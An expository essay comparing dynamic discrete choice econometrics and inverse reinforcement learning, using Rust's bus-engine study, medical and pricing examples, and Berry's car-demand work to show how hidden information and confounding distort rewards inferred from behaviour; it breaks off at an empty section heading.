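# Hidden demonstrator information and the inference of values from behaviour

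## The demonstrator, the analyst and the choice model they share

Two academic fields have developed methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Dynamic discrete choice (DDC), a branch of econometrics that dates from the 1980s, estimates payoffs from sequences of choices among a finite set of actions, such as whether to work or retire each year. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning that began around 2000, uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The aim is usually to have a machine pursue the same reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the largest published application of IRL is a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips.

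Both fields begin with a record of behaviour. The person who made the choices is the demonstrator (economists say agent, machine learning researchers say expert), and the researcher or algorithm that works from the record is the analyst. The demonstrator nearly always knew things that are missing from the record. For example, a driver brakes for a child who doesn't appear in a log of speeds and positions, or a doctor withholds a drug because the patient mentioned an allergy that wasn't recorded. An analyst who overlooks this hidden information may mistake its effect on a choice for a preference, and conclude that the driver likes stopping on that street or that the doctor has a low opinion of the drug.

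### Harold Zurcher's buses

The standard example in economics concerns Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the existing engine with ordinary maintenance or replaced it with a rebuilt one. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used Zurcher's monthly odometer readings and repair diary for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Replacing an engine cost roughly $7,500 to $9,500. Keeping an old one meant rising running costs and a growing risk of breakdowns on the road, which lose passengers' goodwill. The records did not include the price Zurcher put on that goodwill, so Rust set out to infer it from the decisions.

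A comparison between bus models illustrates the inference. Engines for the newer buses cost about a quarter more to replace than engines for the 1975 buses, yet Zurcher replaced them on average 57,600 miles and 14.6 months sooner. Rust reasoned that the newer buses' operating costs presumably rise faster with mileage.

Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine once it reached a fixed threshold. Rust's explanation was that the odometer is only one indicator of a bus's condition and that Zurcher had others. A driver may have reported that the engine ran smoothly, or a component may have failed. The service bays may have been full that month, or the shop may have run out of rebuilt engines. Zurcher would have known these things, but mileage was the only indicator in Rust's model.

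### State, action, reward and value

Both fields describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. The state s is everything that bears on the decision, and the demonstrator chooses an action a in it. The reward r(s,a) is the immediate payoff. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) gives the chance that state s′ comes next, and the usual assumption is that the demonstrator's beliefs match it. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's reward relative to this period's. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onwards under the best policy, and it satisfies Bellman's equation:

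V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) }, with the sum running over s′.

The expression in braces is the action value Q(s,a), the payoff from taking a now and choosing optimally afterwards. Someone who knows s takes the action with the highest Q, which is unique except in exact ties. So if the record contained the whole state, the same state would always appear with the same action. Real records never show this pattern, so the model assigns them probability zero and the analyst cannot use them to estimate its parameters.

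The older method was to compute the best rule and add a random error to it. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the analyst derives the rule by assuming that the demonstrator optimises, then fits it by assuming that the demonstrator randomly departs from the optimum. Anything that affects the choice but that the analyst cannot see belongs in the problem the demonstrator solves. The state is therefore s = (x,u), where x is the recorded state and u is the hidden information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) bases its survey of the economic methods on the same split. The demonstrator follows a fixed rule in x and u. The analyst has only x, and so finds different actions in what looks like the same situation; π(a|x) is then the probability that u takes a value for which a is the best action.

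### From hidden payoffs to the softmax rule

If u is unrestricted, the analyst cannot infer the demonstrator's values, because hidden facts could explain any behaviour. The standard model reduces u to a private shock ε, one number ε(a) for each action, and makes strong assumptions about ε.

One assumption is that the shock adds to the reward, so the full payoff is r(x,a) + ε(a). In Zurcher's case, a failed component is a large negative ε for keeping the engine, and a full workshop is a large negative ε for replacing it. Additivity restricts what the shock can represent. In a retirement model that Aguirregabiria and Mira use as an example, a shock can make leisure more attractive this year, but it cannot make an extra dollar matter more to one person than to another with the same recorded state.

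Another is conditional independence: given the recorded state, today's shocks say nothing about tomorrow's shocks or tomorrow's state. Formally, the joint transition factors into g(ε′|x′) p(x′|x,a). Rust called this a strong assumption, and a worn part that stays worn for months would already break it. What it buys is that the future depends only on x and a. Write V(x) for the value of a recorded state averaged over the shocks. Then

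Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + β Σ p(x′|x,a) V(x′),

and the demonstrator picks whichever action has the largest Q(x,a) + ε(a).

It remains to choose a distribution for ε. Rust used the type 1 extreme value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, drawn independently for each action. Its cumulative form, shifted to have mean zero, is

P(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−(z + γ))), with γ ≈ 0.577.

The attraction is a piece of algebra, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works through in full. Fix a state x and write Q(a) for Q(x,a). The best action is worth less than z only if every action is worth less than z. Because the shocks are independent, the probability of that is a product, and the product of exponentials collapses into one:

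P(best ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−(z + γ)) · Σ exp Q(a)).

This is the same Gumbel distribution, moved along by log Σ exp Q(a). The original had mean zero, so the average value of the best action is just the size of the move:

V(x) = log Σ exp Q(x,a), summed over the actions a.

The probability that a particular action a wins takes one more step. Its total must land at some z while every rival falls below z. The density of that event is

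exp Q(a) · exp(−(z + γ)) · exp(−exp(−(z + γ)) · Σ exp Q(b)),

and integrating over all z leaves

π(a|x) = exp Q(x,a) / Σ exp Q(x,b), summed over all actions b.

This is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit. It depends only on differences in value. If keeping an engine is worth 2 units more than replacing it in a given state, Zurcher replaces it in about 12 per cent of the months when it is in that state, namely those when the shocks favour replacement by more than 2 units.

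Putting the formula for V back into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + β Σ p(x′|x,a) log Σ exp Q(x′,b).

It has exactly one solution for any reward. The name comes from the logarithm of summed exponentials, a smooth approximation to the maximum that exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Payoffs here are in units of the shock. If the shocks have scale σ, one divides Q by σ inside the exponentials and multiplies the logarithm by σ. As σ shrinks to zero, the softmax approaches the fixed rule that always takes the best action.

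Rust's procedure estimates a reward using two loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for a trial reward, and the outer loop adjusts that reward until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

### The same equations from maximum entropy

Machine learning researchers derived these formulas in a different way. Early IRL researchers had difficulty because many policies, and many rewards, fit the same demonstrations. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose. Their method computes the demonstrator's discounted totals for the features of the record that the reward may depend on, such as miles driven and engines replaced. It then picks the most random policy among all those that reproduce these totals on average.

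Maximising entropy is meant to commit the analyst to nothing beyond what the data require. Gleave and Toyer (2022) justify this with game theory in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum entropy choice minimises the analyst's expected log loss. The entropy must be causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given what the demonstrator could know at that moment. Entropy over whole trajectories also counts the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour a gamble merely because its outcome is uncertain. Rawat and Rust describe this distortion as a risk-seeking bias.

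Solving this problem turns the matching constraints into reward weights, one for each feature. What is left in each state is a small optimisation. Choose probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(a) + H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) is the entropy.

Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(a) − log q(a) = constant, so q(a) is proportional to exp Q(a). The maximum is log Σ exp Q(a). These are again the softmax rule and the soft value, this time derived without private shocks.

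Kang states the match as a theorem. If one model has mean-zero shocks of unit scale and the other has an entropy weight of 1, the same reward and discount factor give both models the same action values, policy and distribution over recorded trajectories, so more data cannot distinguish them.

When a demonstrator in the DDC model takes action a, the shock attached to it averages −log π(a|x). The average of this quantity over the demonstrator's actions is the entropy of the policy. So the term that IRL writes as a bonus for randomness is, in the DDC model, the average payoff the demonstrator got from things the analyst could not see. The rarer the action, the larger the hidden payoff the model assigns to it. When Zurcher replaces an engine in a state where he does so 1 per cent of the time, the model assigns him an average hidden payoff of 4.6 units, whether or not he had a private reason to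 replace it.

### Three readings of apparent randomness

Rawat and Rust treat the interpretation of randomness as one of the main differences between the fields. In the DDC interpretation, the demonstrator never randomises. Zurcher takes the best action each month given everything he knows, and his choices look random to the analyst because they depend on payoffs that only he sees. In the maximum entropy interpretation, the demonstrator prefers mixed strategies for their own sake and gives up some reward to keep his choices unpredictable.

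The second reading is hard to believe as psychology. The economists Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of a policy apart from the rewards it brings. They do mention a possible justification from Matejka and McKay, who derive the softmax rule for people who must make an effort to learn about their options, with entropy measuring how much effort the information takes. But that derivation covers only a single choice, and extending it to a sequence would mean tracking how beliefs change as the person learns. Many users of maximum entropy IRL would probably answer that they never meant it as psychology, only as a cautious way to pick one policy out of many. That defence is fair if the goal is to reproduce behaviour, but weaker if the goal is to find out what somebody values.

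A third reading is that the demonstrator makes errors. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior over reward functions and updates it on the demonstrations. Its likelihood is also a softmax, but over the ordinary action values from Bellman's equation, which use a true maximum instead of a soft one. The demonstrator in this model evaluates each action as if all later choices will be perfect, but chooses imperfectly now. Rust's 1987 complaint about added error terms applies to this model almost word for word. Using the true maximum also changes the predictions. For a given reward, routes with fewer branches become more probable, even when the total rewards are equal. However, such differences cannot be used to test for error if the reward may take any form, because the error model can then also fit any set of choice probabilities with a different reward.

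What a machine should do with the behaviour it has learned from depends on which reading is chosen. Suppose Zurcher replaced an engine at 82,400 miles. If a mechanic had shown him a damaged part, the replacement was correct, and a good assistant would try to find out about the part. If he misjudged, a good assistant would have advised him to wait. If he valued variety for its own sake, the assistant should occasionally replace a sound engine on his behalf, but nobody wants an assistant to do that.

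### Rewards that no record can tell apart

Even if the well-behaved private shocks were the only thing hidden, the analyst could know π(a|x) exactly and still not know the reward.

Rust's own estimates show how much the inferred costs can depend on the foresight assumed. He fitted the model to 8,156 monthly observations under two assumptions, that Zurcher plans far ahead (β = 0.9999) and that he considers only the current month (β = 0). When running costs rise linearly with mileage, the estimated slope is about 27 times steeper for the short-sighted Zurcher, because someone who ignores the future replaces an engine only when it is already very expensive to run, whereas a planner will replace it to avoid a modest extra cost over many months. The log-likelihoods were −6,055.3 for the planner and −6,061.6 for the short-sighted man, a large enough difference for a statistical test to favour the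 planner on the pooled data. The evidence was weaker for the newer buses (p = 0.03) and the 1975 buses (p = 0.05) taken separately. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a replication that cleared up discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data, found modest differences in the estimates and nearly identical p-values.

Even that test depends on the straight-line cost function. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, recall a result of Manski's that any model of a forward-looking person has a static counterpart that predicts the same choices. They then work out exactly how much about the reward function those choices leave undetermined. If the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the payoffs of one reference action, now and later, exactly one reward function fits. Different assumptions about these would give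 another reward function that fits equally well.

Suppose the discount factor, the shock distribution and the transitions are all known. The remaining freedom has a simple form, which computer scientists call potential-based reward shaping. Take any function Φ of the recorded state and change the reward to

r̃(x,a) = r(x,a) + Φ(x) − β Σ p(x′|x,a) Φ(x′).

The reward for each action now includes an added Φ at the demonstrator's current state and a subtracted discounted expected Φ at the next state. Over a whole path these terms cancel in expectation, except for Φ at the starting state, which no action can change. Q(x,a) therefore becomes Q(x,a) + Φ(x), and the extra term drops out of the softmax because it is the same for every action. Conversely, if two rewards produce the same policy under the same transitions and discount factor, they differ only by terms of this form for some Φ.

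Setting Φ = −V gives the member of the family whose reward is log π(a|x), the logarithm of the recorded choice probability. This reward fits perfectly, but it amounts to the claim that Zurcher seldom replaces engines at 100,000 miles because he dislikes replacing them at that mileage. Under it, every state has soft value zero, so future states never affect the choice, and the predicted policy stays the same however the world changes. If the buses ran routes twice as long, log π would leave the predicted replacement probability at each mileage unchanged, though a man who weighs future costs would surely reconsider when to replace engines.

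The usual cure is an anchor action, an action whose reward the analyst takes as known in every state. The arithmetic is encouraging. With |X| states and |A| actions, a reward function has |X||A| unknown numbers and the choice probabilities supply |X|(|A| − 1), so the analyst is short by one number per state, which is what an anchor provides. Call the anchor a₀. The softmax rule gives log π(a₀|x) = Q(x,a₀) − V(x), and substituting the definition of Q gives

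V(x) = r(x,a₀) − log π(a₀|x) + β Σ p(x′|x,a₀) V(x′).

V is the only unknown in this equation, which has a single solution. The analyst can then compute every action value from V, since Q(x,a) = V(x) + log π(a|x), and recover the reward by subtracting the discounted future value from Q.

Kang regards the anchor as a normalisation that excludes no preferences, while Rawat and Rust call the assumption far from innocuous. Both have a point. Any recorded policy is compatible with any choice of anchor payoff, so the choice never worsens the fit. But the anchor action has a true payoff for the demonstrator, and an analyst who assumes the wrong one recovers the wrong reward and may make wrong predictions once the transitions change.

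The bus study relies less on normalisation than Kang suggests in citing engine replacement as an anchor with a known price. Rust estimated the replacement cost. His model assumes, plausibly, that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage and resets the odometer count to zero. Under those assumptions, only a constant Φ preserves the form of the reward. The normalisation is needed only to remove that constant, which it does by setting the running cost of a fresh engine to zero.

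Confounding is a separate problem from this ambiguity. It occurs when hidden information influences the action and is also correlated with the recorded state or the outcome. Shaping leaves the analyst with many possible rewards, including the true one, and an anchor selects one of them, but confounding breaks the link between choice probabilities and rewards that the calculation depends on. If drivers complain more often as engines age, and Zurcher acts on the complaints, an analyst with a correct anchor still gets a single answer that can be wrong.

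### Who knew what

The log might show that a bus stayed in service at 300,000 miles. A driver may have vouched for the engine, the repair diary may have noted an oil leak that nobody told Zurcher about, or there may have been a hairline crack that no one had found. The mileage and the decision are the same in all three cases, but they support different conclusions about Zurcher's costs.

Steinhardt and Evans put this problem to researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on human intentions and values, in a post that the AI Alignment Forum later included in a series on value learning. Stuart Russell and others had proposed IRL as a way for very capable machines to learn what people value. But values never appear in the data, so an algorithm that only has to predict actions gets no signal that it has misunderstood the reasons for them. It can predict actions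 well and still be badly wrong about the reasons. If a person spends 99 days on a dull task to reach a goal on day 100, an algorithm that infers the person enjoys dull tasks will predict 99 days out of 100 correctly. Steinhardt and Evans listed a person's available actions, long-term plans and information among the things an analyst can get wrong, and noted that the analyst can credit the person with either too much information or too little.

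In the example of the driver who vouched for the engine, the demonstrator knows more than the record contains. Steinhardt and Evans observe that a plan may then look irrational when it is optimal for reasons the analyst has missed. The private shock ε represents the least troublesome kind of hidden facts, which are new each month and don't carry over to the next. When hidden facts persist, or are correlated with the recorded state, the analyst will tend to attribute their influence to whichever recorded variable moves with them.

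The unreported oil leak is the reverse case, because the demonstrator knew less than the analyst assumes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes full knowledge cannot explain the trip by a wish for a drink, so it infers something else, perhaps a fondness for walks. Recording more information is the obvious remedy for hidden information, but it does not always help. Adding the café's opening hours to the data improves the inference if the traveller had looked them up, but otherwise makes it worse, because the hours played no part in the choice. The analyst has to establish what the demonstrator believed, including any false beliefs, separately from what was true.

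Neither the demonstrator nor the analyst knows about the crack, and a variable hidden from both often does no harm. In the retirement model that Aguirregabiria and Mira describe, a person decides whether to work before learning of this year's shock to wages. The shock is independent of everything known at the time and does not carry over to the next year. Because the decision depends only on expected earnings, the shock changes what the person earns but not what they decide, and the analyst can average over it just as the person did.

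A variable that nobody sees can still distort the inference if it affects the recorded actions. For example, when a pilot steers a drone through a gust that lasts several seconds, the gust pushes the drone off course and also disturbs the control signal recorded as the pilot's action. Position and action are then correlated for a reason unrelated to the pilot's skill or aims. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes this noise, which neither expert nor imitator sees, from variables that only the expert sees. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the second kind privileged information.

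The distinction changes what a learner should aim for. If the expert responded to a real fact the learner can't see, the response is part of the skill, and the learner should try to infer that fact from the trajectory's history and respond to it too. If a gust of wind moved the controls, the learner should remove its effect, because otherwise it would learn to steer as though the pilot had intended that movement.

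## How hidden information changes the inferred reward

Hidden information can distort an inferred reward even when the demonstrator makes a single decision with no later consequences. With no future to weigh, the value of an action is just its reward, and the softmax rule converts choice frequencies directly into reward differences:

r(x,a) − r(x,b) = ln [π(a|x) / π(b|x)].

If people in state x choose a three times as often as b, the analyst infers that a is worth ln 3 more than b, in units of the private shock. Hidden information can distort this inference through averaging or confounding. Averaging occurs when the hidden information is unrelated to the recorded state, so the analyst infers a single value that blends situations the demonstrator told apart. Confounding occurs when the two are correlated, so the analyst attributes the influence of a hidden variable to a recorded one. Both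 distortions can occur in a single decision, and in a sequence of decisions the resulting errors can also build up over time.

### Unrecorded blood pressure

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of averaging. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors check blood pressure and always choose the better treatment, but the dataset leaves blood pressure out. Benac and colleagues regard this as representative of how researchers already use IRL on hospital records, for instance to study sepsis treatment or the use of ventilation and sedation in intensive care.

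All these patients look the same to the analyst, and 75 per cent of them received B. Under the softmax rule, the inferred reward for B is therefore higher than that for A by ln 3, or about 1.10. An analyst who treats the softmax as a model of error will also conclude that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, although none were.

A machine that maximises the learned reward gives B to everyone, which is the wrong treatment for every patient with low blood pressure. A machine that copied the doctors' frequencies would do worse. It would give A to a random quarter of patients, most of whom should have had B, and 37.5 per cent of all patients would get the wrong treatment.

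Giving everyone B is the best policy for a machine that can't see blood pressure only if the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. Suppose the wrong treatment takes 10 units of health from a patient with low blood pressure and 1 unit from any other patient. Giving everyone B then loses 2.5 units per patient on average, while giving everyone A loses 0.75, so a doctor without a blood pressure cuff should choose A. But doctors who have a cuff choose the right treatment whether the stakes are large or small, so the record still shows a 75–25 split and the learned reward still favours B by 1.10. The analyst can learn from the frequencies how often B is better, but can infer how much better only by assuming a shape for the distribution of the private shocks, and here the assumed shape is wrong.

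Recording outcomes does not fix this by itself. Suppose every correctly treated patient recovers and the hospital logs the recoveries. Then everyone given A or B recovered, which makes A look safe for anybody, although it is right for only one patient in four. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem. When an analyst selects the cases with a particular action, the mix of hidden circumstances among them also changes, so their average outcome can differ from the outcome the action would cause. Once the analyst uses outcomes, blood pressure is a confounder, because it affects both the choice of treatment and how well each treatment works.

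### Prices and quality

Confounding can also arise in the choices themselves. Suppose shoppers see the quality of an item on the shelf, but the sales log contains only its price. Let x be 1 for a high price and 0 for a low one, and let u be 1 for high quality and 0 for low. Compared with leaving the item on the shelf, buying it is worth

−1 − x + 3u

plus a private shock of the standard kind. A high price therefore makes an item less attractive by 1 unit. Shoppers buy low-quality items 27 per cent of the time at the low price and 12 per cent at the high price. For high-quality items the figures are 88 and 73 per cent. At either quality, a higher price means fewer sales.

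Sellers also know the quality and charge for it. Say quality is high in 80 per cent of the high-priced items and 20 per cent of the low-priced ones. The buying rates in the log are then

high price: 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.61

low price: 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.39.

The log odds of buying are +0.44 at the high price and −0.44 at the low one, so the estimated price coefficient is about +0.88, whereas the true value is −1. The analyst wrongly concludes that shoppers prefer higher prices.

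Both distortions contribute to the estimate of +0.88. If half of the items at each price are high quality, only averaging remains. The buying rates are then 0.43 at the high price and 0.57 at the low one, and the estimated coefficient is −0.60. Averaging alone therefore moves the estimate from −1 to −0.60, and the link between price and quality moves it from there to +0.88.

### When the estimate shrinks and when its sign flips

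If the mix of hidden circumstances is the same at every price, the sign is safe. Shoppers facing high quality buy less at the higher price, and so do shoppers facing low quality, so the overall rate must fall as well. The size of the effect is another matter. Let p be the probability of buying for a given u, and P its average over u. When buying becomes slightly more valuable, each p rises by p(1−p) per unit of value. The log odds of the average rise by

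E[p(1−p)] / P(1−P) = 1 − Var(p) / P(1−P),

where E and Var are the mean and variance over u. The inferred effect is therefore too small by the fraction Var(p) / P(1−P), which is about 40 per cent in the shop. The more the hidden fact matters to the choice, the less the recorded ones seem to.

When the hidden payoff simply adds to the others and is unrelated to all of them, this shrinkage reduces the apparent effect of every recorded variable in any given state by the same factor. An analyst can therefore still work out how much extra delivery time a shopper would accept for a lower price. But the analyst will underestimate the overall scale of the effects, so the shopper will look more erratic than they are.

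Confounding has no such limit. In the following figures, the shoppers' preferences stay fixed, with a true price coefficient of −1, and only the way sellers price quality varies.

| High quality among high-priced items | High quality among low-priced items | Buying rate at high price | Buying rate at low price | Estimated price coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.76 | −2.29 |
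| 42% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.62 | −1.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.60 |
| 62% | 38% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.61 | 0.39 | +0.88 |

The estimated effect of price changes sign when more than about 62 per cent of the high-priced items are high quality. Below 50 per cent, good items tend to be cheap, and confounding makes shoppers look more sensitive to price. At 42 per cent, this almost exactly offsets the shrinkage from averaging, so the analyst gets the right answer by luck.

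*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the simpler textbook rule for linear regression. The bias from omitting a variable equals that variable's effect multiplied by the slope from regressing it on the included variable. The estimate changes sign when the bias opposes the true effect and is larger in magnitude. In the shop, the effect of quality is 3 and its slope on price is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the bias is +1.8 and the estimate is +0.8, close to the softmax figure of +0.88.

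The linear rule is less reliable elsewhere in the table. It implies no bias at 50 per cent, where the softmax estimate has already shrunk by two fifths, and it puts the change of sign at 67 per cent instead of 62. These errors arise because the rule compares average values, whereas the log contains average probabilities. Making an unattractive item much worse lowers the average value a lot but barely changes the buying rate, which is already near zero for that item.

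Analysts often ask how strong the influence of omitted variables would have to be to reduce a regression coefficient to zero. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, show that the answer can be falsely reassuring, because a weaker influence may be enough to reverse the coefficient's sign. They examine Oster's delta, a popular measure for linear regressions that compares how closely the hidden variables are tied to the variable of interest with how closely the recorded ones are. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, delta had to reach −32 for a coefficient of exactly zero to fit the data, but a negative coefficient fitted at 0.586. This can happen because several coefficients can be consistent with the same delta, so the possible coefficients can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.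 Masten and Poirier prove that a delta of magnitude 1 or less is always enough to allow a reversal unless the analyst also limits the size of the bias.

### Car buyers and hidden quality

Economists know the shop problem as price endogeneity. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, proposed a way of handling it when the analyst has only market shares. Let s be the share of consumers who buy a given product and s₀ the share who buy none. In the softmax model,

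ln s − ln s₀ = βx − αp + ξ,

where x now stands for the product's recorded features, p is its price and ξ is its hidden quality. Each product has its own ξ, the same for all buyers, so the shares do not blend different qualities together and no averaging takes place. Confounding remains, because sellers who know ξ will set p accordingly. An ordinary regression on price and features then suffers exactly the bias in the linear rule. The remedy is an instrument, a recorded variable that shifts price but is unrelated to hidden quality.

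Berry tested the idea on simulated markets, where the true preferences are known. *Replication* (2020) repeats the exercise with 100 samples of 500 markets, each with two competing firms, and a true price coefficient of −1. When hidden quality mattered modestly to buyers, ordinary regression gave an average estimate of −0.64. When it mattered three times as much, the average was +0.11. Using instruments gave −1.00 and −1.01 in the two cases.

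Confounding between price and hidden quality can also bias the estimated taste for other features. In the simulation, buyers' true taste for the recorded feature was 2, but ordinary regression estimated it at 1.34 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, even though the feature was unrelated to hidden quality. Both the feature and hidden quality raise a product's price, so among products at the same price, those with more of the feature tend to have less hidden quality. Buyers therefore seem to value the feature less than they do.

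In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) applied the approach to 2,217 observations of car models sold in the United States over twenty years. Their data included size, power, fuel costs and whether air conditioning was standard, but not style, prestige or reputation, which buyers and manufacturers knew about. In the simple softmax model, adding instruments changed the price coefficient from −0.089 to −0.216. It changed the coefficient on air conditioning from −0.035, which would mean buyers slightly disliked it, to +1.289.

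Nobody knows the true price coefficient for cars, so the evidence that the correction moved the estimate in the right direction is indirect and comes from how sellers set prices. The uncorrected estimates imply that 1,494 of the 2,217 models had inelastic demand, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise would reduce sales by less than 1 per cent. The manufacturer of such a model could raise its price, take in more money and build fewer cars, so it is hard to see why so many models would have been priced that low. With instruments, the number of models with inelastic demand fell to 22. It fell to zero in the full model of Berry and colleagues, which also lets tastes differ between buyers.

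The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. *Replication* ran the simple model on the car data with fewer instruments and obtained a price coefficient of −0.289, and demand for two car models was still inelastic.

### Why more data and a better fit do not help

If the analyst of the shop's log has 1,000 shopping decisions at each price, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the price coefficient runs from about 0.70 to 1.06. With 100,000 decisions at each price, the interval narrows to about 0.87 to 0.90, so the extra data make the analyst more certain of a coefficient with the wrong sign.

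The error also doesn't show up in the model's fit to the log. The model has an intercept and a price coefficient, and the log contains two buying rates, so the model reproduces them exactly. A neural network given the same log would find the same two rates. Testing on new shoppers would not reveal the error either, provided the shop keeps pricing quality as before. The error appears when somebody changes a price without changing the item. If the shop raises the price of all its cheap stock, the model predicts that the buying rate will rise from 0.39 to 0.61, but it will fall to 0.24.

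Berry and colleagues point out that the problem remains even with detailed records of individual purchases. The analyst could use these records to estimate a separate constant for each car model, but the constant would capture the effect of the model's price as well as its hidden quality, and separating the two requires a further assumption. The same difficulty arises in IRL. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a driving example in which an unrecorded variable leads the method to a policy that performs worse than the human's. In the shop, a record of quality would help, as would price changes unrelated to quality.

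### From varied choices to a mistaken demonstrator

A quarter of the doctors' decisions were judged to be mistakes because the reward depends only on the recorded state x and the treatment. If two patients with the same x received different treatments, then unless the treatments are equally good, one was better for both patients, and one patient got the worse treatment.

The logic is valid, but the second step assumes that x contains everything relevant to the reward. As with Zurcher's buses, optimal choice and a complete record cannot both hold, but we cannot tell from the varied choices which assumption to reject. Benac and colleagues say this depends on whether the analyst has more faith in the data collection or in the doctors. They trust the doctors, and the DDC model likewise assumes that Zurcher chose optimally.

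It is sometimes possible to test whether the recorded features are complete. If the record included every feature of cars that mattered to buyers, and buyers differed only by independent private shocks, a correct model would predict market shares almost perfectly, because the shocks would nearly average out across so many buyers. Berry and colleagues observe that models that make these assumptions fail standard statistical tests with near certainty. In their own data, price and the recorded features accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in average utility between car models, and they attribute the other 61 per cent to hidden characteristics. A poorly chosen formula could account for some of that 61 per cent, but independent mistakes by buyers could not, because they would average out too. Mistakes could account for it only if buyers all misjudged the same car in the same direction, perhaps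 because of an advertising campaign that was missing from the record.

How far to trust completeness depends on the setting. A chess position contains nearly everything that bears on the best move, so when two strong players choose differently from the same position, it is reasonable to suspect that one of them erred. A hospital database contains only a small part of what a doctor saw and heard at the bedside, so when two doctors treat patients with matching records differently, that is weak evidence that one of them erred.

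Doctors do make mistakes, so hidden information and error can occur together. A 75–25 split would also arise if 20 per cent of patients had low blood pressure and doctors wrongly gave A to another 5 per cent. The analyst cannot tell from the frequencies alone how much of the 25 per cent reflects good reasons and how much reflects bad decisions.

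## Conditional independence: hidden shocks without memory

Unlike the shoppers in the previous example, who each made one decision, Zurcher made a decision about the same buses every month, and much of what he knew in March must still have been true in April. A hidden fact that lasts can influence the demonstrator's current decision and, through earlier decisions, the recorded state at the time of that decision. The standard model assumes that this never happens.

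### What the three assumptions claim

One of Rust's three assumptions about the information missing from the record is additive separability, which means that hidden facts can make an action better or worse but can't change how much the demonstrator cares about anything in the record, now or later. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out that their retirement model therefore excludes people's uncertainty about how much money will matter to them in the future. Someone thinking of retiring early may be unsure how much it will matter in ten years, and ignoring this may distort the analyst's estimate of their aversion to risk.

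Conditional independence is the assumption that shocks have no direct effect on the next recorded state, and that any connection between last month's shock and this month's passes through the recorded state. The assumption allows old engines to have worse shocks than new ones, for example, because mileage is recorded. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out that if the shocks in the retirement model are health problems that the data omit, those problems must be serious enough to make someone stop working this year, yet have no direct effect on next year's recorded health.

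The extreme value assumption specifies the distribution of the shocks. They have no upper or lower limit, so every action has some chance of being chosen in every state, and they are independent across actions. That independence fails when one hidden fact affects several options, as when an illness makes a worker less productive in both office and manual jobs. A different distribution would replace the softmax rule with a less convenient formula, but the rest of the model would still hold.

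Conditional independence is harder to do without. Rust called it crucial and found its effect on the results very difficult to assess. His examples of shocks show how strong the assumption is. Under it, a driver's report that the engine runs smoothly cannot help predict next month's shocks. Neither can a shortage of rebuilt engines, however long the supplier usually takes to deliver.

### What the analyst gains

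The assumption makes the model much easier to solve. Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals. Because the future depended only on mileage and the decision, solving the soft Bellman equation meant finding 90 numbers, which took an IBM PC about a minute. If the month's two shocks also affected the future, and the analyst approximated each with just 100 values, the model would have 900,000 states.

It also splits the probability of a bus's history into separate factors, one pair for each month:

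π(a|x) p(x′|x,a).

The analyst can estimate how mileage grows without solving the demonstrator's problem, then fit the reward to the decisions. If the shocks persist, the factors no longer separate, and the analyst has to average over every path the hidden shocks could have taken. Norets (2009), in *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables*, notes that for Rust's data this average can involve more than 200 dimensions.

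Conditional independence helps identification just as much. It makes two buses with the same mileage repetitions of the same experiment, whatever happened to them before. The analyst can count how often Zurcher replaced the engine at that mileage, treat the frequency as π(a|x), and work back to the reward as described earlier. Berry and Compiani (2019), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models*, observe that the policy then often comes directly from the data. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say researchers make it for computational reasons.

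### How lasting information confounds the recorded state

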